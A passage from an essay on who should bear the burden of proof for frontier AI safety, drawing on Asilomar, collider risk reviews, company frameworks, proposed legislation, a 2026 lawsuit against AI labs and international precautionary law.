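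Asilomar is the most useful of these precedents for AI. It shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, and that the burden of proof can be proportionate to the risk and change with the evidence. But Berg's pause lasted seven months and required little sacrifice from its participants, because the field had hardly any industry yet. The biologists could also learn about the danger from small experiments. If a gene did not harm mice in a sealed room, that was at least some evidence that it would be safe elsewhere. A main dispute about AI is whether experiments on weak systems reveal as much about strong ones. Critics of Asilomar have also objected that the scientists who wanted to do the research largely set its rules.

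Physicists have a better kind of evidence about colliders. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared it might create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same substance. The laboratory's director appointed a committee of physicists, who pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. CERN, the European physics laboratory, later used the same kind of argument for its Large Hadron Collider.

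A group of physicists at CERN used such evidence to put the risk from the New York collider below 1 in 50 million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objected that this still allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and that the most cautious limit in the committee's own review allowed 60,000. In a world of about 6 billion people, the latter is a 1 in 100,000 risk of killing everyone. Wasil and colleagues give the same figure as an example of an acceptable risk of losing control of AI, though a critic of the collider reviews considered that limit far too lax.

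The cosmic-ray argument cannot be made about AI, because superintelligence has not occurred in nature and so has no natural safety record. The atmosphere calculation relied on well-tested laws of physics, and there are no comparable laws that predict what a trained model will do. AI developers would have to meet the same burden of proof with much weaker evidence.

Two opponents of the Large Hadron Collider went to court in Hawaii in 2008. They lost, and in 2010 a US appeals court held that they had no right to sue, because a speculative fear of future harm did not count as an injury. The physicists had accepted the burden of showing that the collider was safe, but the court required its opponents to show a credible threat.

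### Where current rules put the burden

OpenAI has accepted, on paper, something close to Yampolskiy's position. In September 2026 it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already puts part of the burden on its own staff. Under the framework, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the "Critical" level the company must have safeguards even during development.

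But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as sufficient. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of its board oversees the result. In November 2026 the company began to let in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They may well find problems the company would have missed, but a burden of proof also needs a judge who can stop a release, and finding a problem does not by itself give them that power.

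OpenAI would like its rivals to follow similar rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of thresholds at which all developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. If every developer followed the same rules, a careful one would lose much less ground to its rivals. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or how a company would pass the check, so nobody can tell yet how heavy the burden would be.

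OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company deals with the two main laws on the subject, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. Both require developers of the most powerful models to assess catastrophic or "systemic" risks and disclose what they are doing about them. Neither requires a company to get a licence before it trains such a model.

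Anthropic's draft bill of 2026 would put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential text in October, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. Evaluators of AI models would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

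Such a rule is defensible because a judge can protect companies from officials who act on a whim or to favour a rival, and because a government that can stop any model without giving reasons has a dangerous power. But "imminent" is a very demanding standard for this danger. If AI research speeds up as quickly as Anthropic's employees fear, the government might have only weeks between the first convincing evidence and the point where stopping no longer helps. Most of the evidence it needed would also be on the company's computers. In the earlier example, where the risk could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the government would certainly lose.

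At the other extreme, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. A flat ban goes further than a burden of proof, because a company with excellent evidence of safety would still have to persuade lawmakers to change the law. Its supporters, unlike people who ask only for proof of safety, therefore have to argue either that no developer could produce good enough evidence in the near future, or that people should not build a superintelligence even if it is safe. The definition of a precursor matters as much as the ban, because a broad one could cover systems that millions of people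 already use, as the article's title suggests.

On November 12, 2026, several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. As Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

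People who sue normally have to prove their case, so the nonprofits bear the burden of proof that they want to place on developers. The collider case is a bad sign for them, and private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law must also show that they have lost money or property. But the nonprofits have evidence that the collider's opponents lacked. CERN's physicists insisted that their machine was safe, whereas Amodei, in an interview that Wasil and colleagues cite, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10 to 25 percent. His estimate is an opinion, with the same weaknesses as other estimates of doom, but an executive who believes it can hardly dismiss the danger as speculative fiction. If the nonprofits ask for a temporary order, they may also benefit from a rule in California's courts that is much like Price's argument in form, under which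 the greater the harm from waiting, the less certain the plaintiffs' eventual victory has to be.

### The argument from international law

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, think states may already have a duty to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about whether the danger exists. They argue that the precautionary principle has spread from environmental treaties to public health and dangerous technologies, and has become a general principle of international law. Combined with the human right to life, it would create this duty. They compare AI with climate change in the early 1990s. Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," because small island states feared that they would be under water before the science was settled.

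They also argue that developers should carry the burden of proof, and that states should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms. Environmental law has precedents for this. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that dumping would not endanger people or marine life.

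Reversing the burden of proof is the weakest part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the idea has not yet received enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice considered it in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting their treaty, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Requiring a product's effects to be fully understood would also set a standard that no AI model meets today and few medicines would meet.

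International law better supports a more modest claim, that states may restrict AI before anyone has proved it dangerous. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio would easily qualify as such sources. A country that restricted advanced AI on their advice could use this reasoning to defend itself against a trade complaint, but no settled rule would prevent other countries from going ahead with the research.
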